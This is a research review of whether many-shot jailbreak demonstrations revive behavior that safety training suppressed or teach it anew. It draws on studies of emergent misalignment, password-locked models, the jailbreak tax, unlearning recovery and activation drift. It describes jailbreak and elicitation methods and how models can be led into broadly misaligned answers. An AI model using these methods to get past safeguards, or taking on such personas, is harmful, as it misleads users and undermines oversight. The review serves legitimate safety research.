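The question-and-answer format had almost no effect when labels marked the answers as bad or as someone else's. The request to continue had a large effect even when the harmful text was in documents, but no effect when the documents contained safe advice of matching length. Across both subjects, none of the replies to the 35 unrelated questions were misaligned after safe documents, compared with 54.3% after harmful ones. Harmful text and the request to continue it therefore each had little effect without the other.

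The researchers acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would produce the same result, since a model that follows a request to continue bad advice will give bad advice. The rows with an explicit request therefore provide little evidence about latent behavior. The plain demonstrations are more relevant because there the model inferred from the format alone that it should continue.

Weakened refusal can't explain the effect either, because most of the final questions, like those in the insult experiments, contained nothing for the model to refuse.

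### Models that showed no gap

Other models responded much less, or not at all. xAI's Grok 4.1 showed a gap of 10.9 points with financial advice and 12.5 points with demonstrations of false beliefs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 showed a gap of about 6 points with false beliefs and almost none with financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies in either condition.

The tests of those last three models had only 32 replies per condition. If an effect as weak as Kimi's were present and the replies were independent, such a test would miss it about one time in eight. The zeros are good evidence against an effect as large as Gemini's, but can't rule out a small one. Liu and colleagues also tested several open Qwen and Mistral models, some with up to 128 demonstrations, and found no consistent gap. Most of these models refused or became incoherent.

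The differences between models make it hard to use the effect to measure what safety training left behind. Training may have removed a misaligned way of answering from Claude Opus 4.8 but not from Gemini. Or Claude may still be able to imitate an invented assistant's replies but have learned not to treat them as a guide to its own.

Grok's behavior shows that a model can make such distinctions. The researchers presented the bad advice either as the assistant's earlier replies or as text returned by a software tool, then asked the model to continue the pattern. With financial advice, Gemini gave misaligned replies 52.4% of the time in the first case and 44.8% in the second, while Grok did so 35.2% and 1.0% of the time. Grok evidently could produce such answers, but mostly did so only when the examples appeared as its own earlier replies. The difference was not statistically significant after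 correction for multiple comparisons, although the estimated interval excluded zero.

### Could eight examples teach so much?

The eight financial answers in one of these sets came to fewer than 300 words. It seems unlikely that so little text about money could teach a model how a misaligned assistant would answer questions about philosophy, wishes and society. On the revival reading, the model had already learned a misaligned way of speaking in pretraining, and the examples only had to indicate that it should use it.

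Some of the "broad misalignment" may come from learning a simple rule. One user in the test set felt isolated after moving abroad. After demonstrations of bad advice, Gemini recommended cutting off friends and family at home to force full immersion in the new country. When the same advice appeared in documents instead, it recommended learning some of the language and getting to know people gradually. The rule "always recommend the drastic option" would explain the first reply, and eight examples could plausibly teach a rule that short, since large models learn arbitrary labels quickly.

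Demonstrations of false beliefs fit this rule less well, since a common misconception needn't be drastic, but they still produced a gap of 16.4 points in Gemini. "Give a wrong answer" would cover them, but the model would have to apply that rule to questions about values, which have no agreed factual answer. Either rule is so short that it specifies only the kind of reply to give. The model needs a great deal of earlier knowledge to work out what drastic advice to a lonely emigrant would look like.

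The strongest evidence that the model drew on earlier knowledge comes from prompts with no examples at all. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini a short description of a misaligned persona instead:

| Subject | Eight demonstrations | Description only |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 41.4% | 68.8% |
| Extreme sports | 23.4% | 42.2% |
| False beliefs | 17.2% | 32.8% |

A description of a safe persona produced no misaligned replies. Since a description works better than the demonstrations, the model could already turn a brief account of a character into answers on many subjects. The demonstrations may be a less direct way of giving that account. Eight examples are therefore very unlikely to have taught Gemini the whole range of misaligned answers, but it remains unclear whether the model was reviving a suppressed behavior or using a general ability to play whatever character the prompt indicates.

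### The role-play explanation

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how this might work. A language model learns from text written by and about a vast range of people. When it continues a dialogue, it maintains a distribution over the characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one at the start, and each new line narrows that distribution.

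They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to think of an object for the user to guess. The model never chooses an object and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, so if the user asks it to reveal the object several times from the same point, it may name a different one each time. Bad financial advice could narrow the possible characters in a similar way. Many callous or reckless characters might give such advice, and whichever one the model continues with will also have views on other subjects.

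Marks and colleagues apply the same idea to models after safety training. They suggest asking what sort of character would give a particular answer to a given question. Someone who secretly puts security flaws in a user's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes the assistant more likely to be malicious. If the user asks for insecure code, writing it isn't a sign of malice, and training on the same code doesn't produce broad misalignment.

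The documents in the prompting experiment fit this explanation well. Bad advice quoted from a third party is evidence about that party, and only weak evidence about the character the model is playing. The explanation also fits a much older, more benign example. Before developers routinely fine-tuned assistants, they could get a base model to act as one by starting the prompt with sample conversations; Marks and colleagues cite a prompt with fourteen. Such a prompt can't demonstrate every task a helpful assistant might perform, but it can show the model what kind of character to continue. A few examples can therefore change behavior broadly even when training hasn't suppressed that behavior.

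Evidence from fine-tuning partly supports the role-play explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced internal features that control misalignment to a sample of a million web documents. The best matches included recurring stories about villains and domination. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on bad advice made even helpful-only models broadly misaligned. Those models had no safety training, so the loss of its effects can't fully explain why misalignment spread.

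Other results suggest that a single, coherent character is too simple an explanation. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of narrowly bad behavior. Some of the resulting models acted harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others acted harmfully but identified as aligned AI systems. A character who lies about itself could produce the second pattern, but an explanation that allows both honest and dishonest harmful characters predicts very little about what a model will say about itself.

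Zhao and Wu (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that models have a shared default persona and local ones tied to particular contexts. The effects of fine-tuning would spread widely if it altered the default persona, but would tend to stay in one context if it altered a local one. This could help explain why the effects of narrow training only sometimes spread. However, their experiments changed the models' weights, and the same division might not hold when prompts change the behavior.

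Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, and say it's unclear how well the role-play metaphor applies after reinforcement learning. Several recent models don't show the effect, which suggests that training can at least make a model much less likely to change character in response to a few invented replies.

### Is playing a character a form of revival?

Role-play has features of both readings. The model draws on characters it learned in pretraining, as the revival reading holds. But the demonstrations may require a combination that the model has never produced, such as an AI assistant that gives reckless advice about scuba diving and then discusses ethics just as recklessly.

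Shanahan and colleagues argue that a jailbreak shows the base model can produce disagreeable characters, which is unsurprising given the range of human behavior in its training text. In their view, it doesn't expose the model's true voice, because a base model has no single voice. This doesn't settle whether jailbreaks revive latent behavior, though. A harmful character could be easier to bring back because the model had played it before, whether or not it was the model's true voice.

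The savings measure gives a clearer answer. A control model could be trained on just as many stories about reckless and malicious people, but no examples of an assistant behaving like them. If it needed as many demonstrations as the safety-trained model to become broadly misaligned, the general ability to play characters would be enough to explain the misalignment. If it needed many more, the safety-trained model would have kept something specific to misaligned assistants.

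Researchers could first run an easier test that requires no new pretraining. They could give Gemini eight demonstrations of an unusual but harmless character, such as an adviser who is absurdly cautious about money, and check how often its replies on unrelated subjects are also absurdly cautious. If this character spread at about the same rate as the reckless one, researchers would not need to suppose that misaligned characters have any special status in the weights. The safe documents in the existing experiment don't provide this comparison, because the judge scored replies for misalignment and couldn't detect the spread of harmless traits.

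### From eight examples to hundreds

These are few-shot results on mostly harmless questions, so they apply to many-shot jailbreaks only by analogy. A typical many-shot attack has to overcome the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, whereas here the model only had to give a worse answer to a question it would have answered anyway.

Adding demonstrations also had a different effect. Liu and colleagues varied the number shown to Gemini, using one set of examples for each subject. The table gives the share of coherent replies that were misaligned:

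| Demonstrations | Financial advice | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| 16 | 27.4% | 17.2% |
| 32 | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| 48 | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| 64 | 7.8% | 12.7% |

With demonstrations of bad financial advice, the effect was about as strong after two demonstrations as after eight, then became much weaker as refusals increased. A many-shot jailbreak, by contrast, gets stronger over the same range. Longer prompts may have made the bad advice easier to recognize as an attack, but the researchers used only one set of examples, so they couldn't tell whether the decline came from the number of demonstrations, the prompt length, or the particular examples they added.

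The insult experiments on Claude 2.0 are a closer match because they also used harmless questions and needed few demonstrations. But every demonstration contained an insult, so the model could answer a new question with an insult without inferring anything else about the character.

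## Tests on models whose training history is known

Nobody knows how Claude 2.0 or Gemini would have responded to a many-shot prompt if their pretraining text had contained no insults, crimes or bad advice. Researchers can avoid this problem by building or choosing a model that they know either learned a behavior and then had it suppressed, or never learned it.

Arora and colleagues' toy models had a known training history, but they produced only strings of symbols. Studies of larger models give much clearer answers about knowledge than about willingness. They also show that a prompt can fail to bring out something that is certainly still in the model.

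### Capabilities hidden behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as already having a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well. A prompt isn't reasonable if it effectively supplies the capability. For example, if the task is translating single words from French to English, it is reasonable to tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to include a French-English dictionary in the prompt.

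By this standard, a prompt with two hundred insulting replies is similar to the dictionary example, while one with two hundred answered biology questions is a better test of whether the model knows the answer to another.

The researchers then built models with hidden capabilities. They fine-tuned each one to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions. Next, they tried to recover the hidden capabilities by fine-tuning the models without the password.

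For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. A single solved programming problem is too little to teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been in the weights.

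Poor demonstrations provide even better evidence of latent ability, because they could hardly have taught the models to be more accurate than the demonstrations were. After seeing demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models became more accurate than Llama 7B. On two of the four tasks, accuracy rose slightly even when the demonstrations came from the weak model that the locked model was already imitating.

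The same reasoning would work for prompts. Researchers could fill a prompt with mediocre solutions to mathematics problems and compare the model's own solutions with them. If the model did clearly better than its examples, and a matched model that had not been trained on mathematics did not, the improvement would have come from the weights.

But we can't assume that prompts would unlock these models as easily as fine-tuning did. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their models a poor fit for evaluating jailbreaks because they made no special effort to build in resistance. The researchers trained the multiple-choice model to answer badly unless it saw the password, even though its prompts contained one correctly answered question. A many-shot prompt might therefore fail only because the model had learned to disregard correct examples.

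Fine-tuning may also hide a capability less thoroughly than other training would. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some learned all the functions before learning to hide half of them, while others learned to hide that half from the beginning. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as much data, though the amount was still small. Experiments that hide a capability with a short final stage of training may therefore overstate how easy recovery is.

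### Models trained to refuse mathematics

To measure what a jailbreak recovers, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They avoided harmful requests because few people can judge whether a dangerous answer is correct. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and 1,000 school mathematics problems, and measured each model's accuracy before making it refuse.

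They produced the refusals in three ways. They used a system prompt to tell the model not to answer questions on the subject, fine-tuned it on several thousand refusals, or reworded mathematics problems to mention crimes or weapons so that its existing safety training made it refuse. To check that the rewording hadn't made the problems harder, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

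Llama 3.1 70B originally answered 79.2% of the biosecurity questions and 93.9% of the mathematics problems correctly. It refused 99.6% of the mathematics problems with the system prompt and 95.5% after fine-tuning. The researchers then tried eight kinds of jailbreak, including many-shot prompts with 50, 100 or 200 examples on the forbidden subject.

They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

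tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only questions the model answered. If a model originally got 80% right and after the attack gets 60% of its answers right, the tax is 25%.

With many-shot prompts, Llama 3.1 70B and the 405-billion-parameter version largely kept their original accuracy on both subjects. An attack called PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers, reduced the 70B model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 91%.

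This is good evidence that the knowledge survived. The demonstrations answered other questions, so they can't explain why the model did about as well on new questions as it had before it learned to refuse. The fine-tuning doesn't seem to have caused general damage, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.6% on questions in the humanities and social sciences before it learned to refuse mathematics and 84.6% afterwards.

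The small tax could partly reflect which questions the model answered. Suppose a many-shot prompt gets answers to only 200 of 1,000 questions, mostly ones the model found easy. Its accuracy on those 200 could then match its original average on all 1,000, even if it had become worse at every question. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the model's accuracy before and after on the same 200 questions.

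Many-shot prompts often failed to overcome the refusals. With the system prompt in place, they got Llama 3.1 70B to answer fewer than 20% of the biosecurity questions. A system prompt changes no weights, so the model still had the same knowledge and habits as it did without the prompt. If a developer ran the same attack after safety training and saw the same result, it would be weak evidence that the training had removed anything.

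The study is less informative about willingness. The models had answered mathematics problems before the researchers intervened, so a successful attack brought back something they used to do. But the study had no matched model that had never answered such problems, and the demonstrations might have taught that model to answer them just as quickly. Any experiment that suppresses a task and then recovers it with demonstrations would need such a model for comparison. Arora and colleagues credit Xhonneux et al. with a result of this kind.

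### When prompts miss knowledge that retraining finds

Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge from a trained model instead of only teaching it to refuse. One of the simplest, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse on the chosen material, so the model becomes less likely to produce it.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) applied this method to the open model Yi-6B. The model's score on the chosen material fell from 78.90 to 0.00. Five demonstrations in the prompt raised it only to 0.01, and jailbreak prompts also failed. Retraining the weights brought the score back to 78.21.

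Anyone who tested this model only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was permanently gone. But five demonstrations are far fewer than a many-shot attack uses, and hundreds might have worked better.

In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), researchers recovered some supposedly unlearned knowledge from other models by emphasizing certain key words from the question. They changed only the prompt and always took the model's most probable output. This method recovered about twice as much as randomly sampling the model's answers. The researchers think unlearning had shifted the model's focus away from those words without deleting what it knew. Emphasizing a word doesn't give the model the answer, so this is closer to revival than most jailbreaks are.

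Researchers who retrain a model on the material it was supposed to forget may simply be teaching it that material again. A complete recovery would then look the same whether or not the model had retained any of it.

### Testing facts that the attacker never supplied

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, prevent such reteaching by using facts that give no useful information about one another. After a developer has tried to remove all the facts from a model, an attacker retrains it on a random subset and tests it on the rest. The retraining may undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, but it can't teach the ones in the test.

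Their definition of removal is strict. Take the question whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948. Now imagine a world in which it was 1949, where a model learned that date and then went through the same unlearning. If the unlearning had truly removed the fact, the two models' weights would not differ in any way that depended on the answer. In symbols,

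I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ stands for the weights after the original training, U is the unlearning procedure, and I measures how much information the final weights carry about Y. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so the researchers use accuracy on the held-out facts as a rough guide.

The researchers tested mainly Llama 3 8B, using separate sets of questions about academic subjects, biosecurity and the years of historical events. They split each set into five parts of 157 questions, retrained the model on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. For the main results, they adjusted the unlearning so that it reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

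Retraining restored at least 88% of the original accuracy for every unlearning method tested, so most of the supposedly removed information had evidently stayed in the weights.

The percentage slightly overstates the recovery, because a model can get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 60%, an 88% recovery would mean a score of about 53%. The model would then have recovered about 79% of the original's advantage over guessing. The conclusion still holds after this correction, but small differences between recovery rates don't mean much.

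A control with random data supports the method. The researchers invented people's names and birth years, so that learning one fact could not help with another. They took a model that had never learned any of these birth years, retrained it on some, and tested it on others. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so retraining on some facts does little to help a model answer questions about others it never learned.

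When another model learned the birth years through fine-tuning before unlearning, one method left most of the information recoverable. With the other two, the recovery rate was below 35%. Guessing alone would give about 25% if the original model had answered nearly everything correctly, which suggests that little of the information survived. The researchers conclude that tests on facts from fine-tuning can make unlearning look more effective than it is on facts from pretraining.

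### How held-out facts could work in a prompt

The same design would suit many-shot prompts, and would be simpler because prompting doesn't change the weights. Researchers could teach a model the birth years of several hundred invented people, then train it to refuse questions about them. They would put perhaps 128 of these people in the prompt with their correct birth years, then ask about others from the set. A control model would go through the same stages without being taught the birth years.

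Suppose, using invented numbers, that the suppressed model chose the right year 70% of the time and the control 27%. The demonstrations could have taught both models the format and shown them that the assistant now answers such questions, but they couldn't have supplied the missing years, so the suppressed model must have kept them.

Another version of the prompt could give wrong years for the 128 people. If the suppressed model still became more accurate about people not in the prompt, the demonstrations would only have needed to show an assistant answering questions about birthdays. If it became more accurate only after correct examples, they would have needed to show something more specific, perhaps that the assistant was truthful. In either case, the model would have drawn the held-out years from its weights.

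A low score would be harder to interpret because, as with Yi-6B, the facts might be in the weights but the prompt might not retrieve them. Researchers should therefore also retrain the suppressed model on some of the facts and test it on the rest. Deeb and Roger warn that even retraining may fail if a model hides each fact in a different way, because recovering some facts would then not help recover the others.

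The bigger limitation is that most jailbreaks concern behavior, and one example of a behavior is usually enough to predict the next. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their design doesn't cover skills, such as programming.

Researchers could partly get around this by making the behavior depend on arbitrary facts. For example, they could invent 200 towns and train a model to answer questions about a random half of them rudely and the other half politely. They would then train it to be polite about all of them. Finally, they would give it a prompt showing 50 of the rude towns and 50 of the polite ones, each with its original kind of answer, and ask about the remaining 100.

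A model that learned only from the prompt could learn to be rude about some towns, but not which of the remaining towns to be rude about. If the tested model is ruder about the remaining towns it was originally trained to be rude about than about the remaining polite ones, the pattern must have survived in its weights. The polite towns serve as the control. A negative result wouldn't show that the behavior was gone, because a model could lose the list of towns and keep a general tendency to be rude.

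### Knowledge that a model never had

A model that never read about a subject can't have retained knowledge of it, which avoids the doubt that unlearning leaves about what remains. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. They also trained an otherwise matching model on the unfiltered text.

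The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions that are related to biological threats but not dangerous themselves. Many such questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the full set right. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a second version, they measured the probability the model assigned to each option separately, instead of showing the options together.

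The unfiltered model scored 43.2% on the first version and 36.3% on the second, compared with 25% for guessing. The filtered models scored lower on both, and no better than chance on the second, while their general abilities seemed unaffected. Models with the knowledge score only a fairly small amount higher on these tests than models without it, so a modest recovery might not show up.

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This form of training scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material. They then had one model that had never learned the material and another that had learned it and then had it suppressed. They attacked both with prompts containing 16 other questions and their answers.

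On these few-shot prompts, the suppressed models resisted better than the filtered ones. Someone using such prompts to find out which model still had the knowledge would have picked the wrong one. Fine-tuning gave the opposite result. Training on encyclopedia text unrelated to biological threats quickly undid the circuit breaking but gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge. Since that text couldn't have taught the missing biology, the suppressed models must still have had it. The filtered models also resisted far better when the researchers trained them directly on the missing subject, through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

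These results and the many-shot failures in *The Jailbreak Tax* show that a successful prompt can reveal knowledge a model kept, but a failed one is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. This limits how useful many-shot prompts are for auditing safety training, even if they do work by reviving latent behavior.

### Putting the missing text in the prompt

Kyle O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could make up for missing knowledge. They had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The tested model saw only the question in the "closed-book" version, and both the question and the abstract in the "open-book" version.

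With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models performed well, like the unfiltered model, so they could still use the information. But filtered models that were also trained with circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when the answer was in the prompt. No combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test.

Performance on the open-book questions recovered, but the prompt supplied the knowledge. An abstract that contains the answer provides that knowledge in the same way the French-English dictionary does.

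Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had already argued that removing knowledge can't prevent a model from using it later. In their example, a model knows what a cat is and what "big" and "striped" mean, and a developer removes every trace of the word "tiger". The model needs "big" and "striped" to describe a zebra, so the developer can't remove those without damaging it. A user can then describe a tiger as a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

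Their argument covers even perfect unlearning, which would leave a model just like one that had never seen the removed text. In their notation, a model M̂ that has lost some material can behave as the original M did once a prompt restores it:

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

Here X̂ stands for the removed material. They conclude that developers also need to filter what goes into and comes out of a model.

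The paper makes an argument and reports no experiments. The open-book test supports its simplest case, in which the prompt gives the answer outright. The test doesn't show that a model can rebuild a forbidden idea from harmless parts, which is the more interesting claim. Also, someone who can supply the full description may not need much help from the model. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about attackers who can search for the same information themselves.

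The simple case is enough, though, to show that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that a behavior survived. A model that had never learned the material answered correctly once the prompt supplied it, so correct answers can't show that a model retained material that its prompt might have contained.

### A pair of models with and without harmful text

Besides the open-book test, which concerned knowledge, the same researchers ran an experiment on willingness that comes close to the comparison needed in the dispute about many-shot jailbreaking. They took two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from Maini et al. (2025). One was pretrained on ordinary text, and the other on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful material. Both were then instruction-tuned.

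They attacked both models with several methods, including few-shot prompts and fine-tuning, and tested the models on 250 harmful requests not used in the attacks. GPT-4o graded whether each reply tried to comply and whether it would have been useful.

The filtered model was substantially more vulnerable to few-shot prompts on average, and it was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning. If demonstrations worked mainly by reviving behavior from pretraining, the filtered model should have been harder to jailbreak.

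Kyle O'Brien and colleagues explain the contrast with their other results by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, such as toxicity or trying to comply with a harmful request. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in only a few documents, so a filter can keep it from a model. A model may pick up a propensity from many sources, without needing any such fact.

This result counts against the idea that demonstrations can elicit compliance only if the model was trained on a lot of harmful text. But it doesn't measure savings cleanly, because that requires two models that behave alike without demonstrations, and the averages cover several versions of each model, some with added defenses. The researchers also caution that findings on such small models may not extend to large ones.

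A more basic problem is that the filter may have changed the models' ability to refuse. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize it as harmful, and a model that has read little about crime or cruelty may be worse at this. Maini et al. proposed a similar explanation for similar results of their own. If so, the filtered model might have needed fewer demonstrations because its refusals were weaker to begin with, which would have hidden any advantage the other model gained from its history.

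Instruction tuning also gave both models a strong general habit of answering questions. The filtered model could comply with a harmful request just by extending this habit to one more kind of question. So probably no useful chat model could serve as a control that has never learned to comply. Insults are a better choice for a controlled experiment, because ordinary instruction tuning doesn't teach a model to be rude.

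### Matching models on everything but their past

*DANGERLENS* (2026), a more recent study, controls both the models' history and their safety training, but recovers the behavior through fine-tuning. It started with Qwen1.5 models of three sizes. For each size, one copy received safety training directly. Another copy first learned to comply with 1,000 harmful requests and then received the same safety training, with the same settings and example order. The two copies ended up refusing at similar rates.

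The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on harmful examples and tracked how often each one complied with requests from HarmBench. At all three sizes, the copy with the harmful past gave way sooner. Each result was an average over three training runs. The measure can be written as

difference = [R_prior(q) − R_prior(0)] − [R_control(q) − R_control(0)]

where R is the rate of harmful compliance, q is the number of harmful examples in the new training, "prior" refers to the copy with the harmful past, and "control" to the other one. A positive difference means that the first copy's rate rose more.

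So two models can refuse equally often and still differ in how easily harmful behavior returns. This fits the definition of latent behavior by savings, though the test used retraining instead of prompting. However, the control came from the same pretrained Qwen model, whose training data presumably included a great deal of harmful text. The difference therefore shows that 1,000 further examples had a lasting effect, but it doesn't measure the effect of pretraining.

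The formula would work for a many-shot experiment if q counted demonstrations in a prompt. The comparison proposed earlier, between a suppressed model and a control, would be more informative with two further models:

| Model | Pretraining text | Later training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | Includes insulting replies to questions | Safety training | Shows how quickly a suppressed behavior returns |
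| Control | Includes the same insults, but never as replies | The same safety training | Shows how quickly a prompt teaches the behavior |
| Unsuppressed | Includes insulting replies to questions | Equally long training without the safety examples | Confirms that the model learned the behavior in the first place |
| Other habit | Replaces the insulting replies with riddles | The same safety training, plus examples that suppress riddles | Shows whether learning any odd way of replying makes insults easier to pick up |

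The last model serves the same purpose as the version that learned wrong answers in Zhou's relearning experiment. Zhou also rotated facts through the three histories, so that easy facts didn't all end up on one side of the comparison. Researchers could do the same with three odd ways of replying, such as insults, riddles and rhymes. One model would learn insults, another riddles and another rhymes, and all three would then learn to reply normally. For each habit, one model would have learned it before and the other two would serve as controls. If insults are easier to teach than rhymes, the difference would show up in the controls too.

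Besides comparing the models' starting points, the researchers would check that all of them can recognize an insult, since the filtered chat model may have been easier to jailbreak partly because it was worse at recognizing harm. Many-shot prompts of increasing length could then produce several different results:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The suppressed model needs fewer demonstrations than both the control and the model that learned riddles | The insulting behavior survived safety training |
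| The suppressed model and the riddle model both need fewer than the control | Learning to change its manner of reply helped, whatever the manner |
| All three need about the same number | The prompt taught the behavior, and any trace of the past made little difference |
| The control needs the fewest | Safety training worked less well on the control, or gave the suppressed model specific resistance to insults |
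| No model becomes insulting | These prompts are too weak to show what the weights contain |

Random variation could easily hide a small difference. With 400 test questions, a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Two training runs on the same data can also produce somewhat different models, and asking more questions doesn't reduce that variation. The researchers would need to train each kind of model several times, which is affordable only if the models are fairly small.

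Kyle O'Brien and colleagues have publicly released some of the models needed for the knowledge comparison (filtered, unfiltered and circuit-broken), so other researchers could run it with longer prompts and held-out facts without paying for pretraining. To test insults more cheaply, researchers could follow *DANGERLENS* by fine-tuning one copy of an existing model to produce insults, suppressing that behavior, and then comparing the copies using prompts.

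Testing a fine-tuned copy might give a misleading answer about behavior learned in pretraining. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, two of the three unlearning methods seemed to remove most of what a model had learned through fine-tuning, but all three left facts from pretraining largely recoverable. If behavior works the same way, safety training might erase rudeness from a short round of fine-tuning but leave rudeness from pretraining intact. In that case, finding no savings in the fine-tuned copy wouldn't rule out savings in a model like Claude 2.0.

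## What demonstrations change inside the model

The experiments so far mostly compared what models wrote. With open models, researchers can also examine the computation behind an answer, which might show whether a many-shot prompt revives behavior already in the weights or teaches something new. They have found internal changes that grow with the number of demonstrations, and components that copy from demonstrations. These findings don't support one explanation as clearly as they first appear to.

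### Activations, directions and attention heads

A language model represents each token in a prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates that list in every layer. Unlike the model's weights, activations change from one prompt to the next. A Qwen3 model examined in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, has 94 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token.

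A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, so a change in activations has a direction. To find the direction for a trait, researchers often average the activations over texts that show the trait (A) and over texts that don't (B), and subtract:

d = mean(A) − mean(B)

Researchers can then measure how far a prompt moves the model's activations along a direction d. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of d to its activations as it runs. Bigelow and colleagues credit Arditi et al. (2024) with controlling refusal this way, using a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

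Attention heads are the parts of each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Without them, a demonstration could not affect the answer to a later question. Researchers test what a head does by disabling it, often by setting its output to zero, and checking how the model's answers change.

### A drift away from refusal

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Kejia Chen and colleagues tracked how a model's activations on a harmful request change as more harmful demonstrations precede it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations. First they gave each model harmful and harmless prompts without demonstrations and used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the activations varied most. Then they plotted the activations at the last token of each many-shot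 prompt on those two axes.

With one demonstration, the activations lay among those for harmful prompts, which the models normally refuse. As demonstrations were added, the activations moved gradually towards those for harmless prompts, and with sixteen they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side.

All three readings predict some drift like this, so the drift alone can't distinguish between them. To check for weakened refusal, the researchers needed harmless demonstrations or meaningless text of the same length, but they used neither. They also fitted the axes to short, isolated prompts, so some of the drift might just reflect prompt length.

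It is also unclear what the models stopped representing. *HARC* (2026) treats harmfulness and refusal as two separate directions, and reports that some jailbreaks exploit cases in which a model activates only one of them. A model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it, or fail to represent the harm at all. Axes fitted to harmful and harmless prompts mix the two directions, because the model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones. Measuring each direction separately would help distinguish these cases. If the harmfulness signal stayed strong while the refusal signal faded, the demonstrations would have changed the model's tendency to refuse, not its representation of the request as harmful.

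Crossing to the harmless side doesn't seem to be enough for a successful attack, either. Qwen's activations had crossed by 16 demonstrations, but at 32 the attack still succeeded on fewer than half of the requests. (The paper reports this rate as 39.5% in one place and 22.0% in another.) Chen and colleagues didn't test whether reversing the drift restores refusal, so the drift might cause compliance or just accompany it.

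### Does the drift amount to fine-tuning?

Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as a temporary form of harmful fine-tuning. Their formula for the change in activations, ΔZ, is

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) Σᵢ ∇Z · ∇Lᵢ

According to the formula, the prompt moves the activations in the same direction as one small step of training on the demonstrations would. N is the number of demonstrations, and Lᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th harmful answer. ∇Lᵢ describes how that loss changes with the weights, and ∇Z describes how the activations change with them. η is an effective learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

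The paper says it proves the equivalence, but its derivation assumes most of it. The derivation defines the activations after a many-shot prompt as those the model would have after a gradient step, then works out what a small gradient step does. The researchers never fine-tuned a model on the same demonstrations to see whether its activations moved the same way. In their limitations section, they more cautiously call the analysis an approximation that leaves out details of the architecture and of each model's safety training.

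The formula doesn't obviously predict a growing drift, because it divides by N. If the effective learning rate η stays fixed, sixteen similar demonstrations should move the activations about as far as one does. For the drift to grow, η would have to increase with prompt length, and the paper gives no reason why it should.

The researchers also borrow a result that processing each token of context has the same effect on a layer as a small change to its weights. But this applies to all context, whether it revives behavior the model has already learned or teaches it something new, so it doesn't help distinguish between the two.

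The paper's explanation for the defense has a similar gap. The attack on Llama succeeded 63.5% of the time without a defense, 58.0% with the safe demonstration at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it after the harmful request. The paper attributes this to an opposing shift in the activations at the request. But Llama processes text from left to right, so a demonstration placed after the request can't change the activations there, only later ones. The defense may work well, but its success is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

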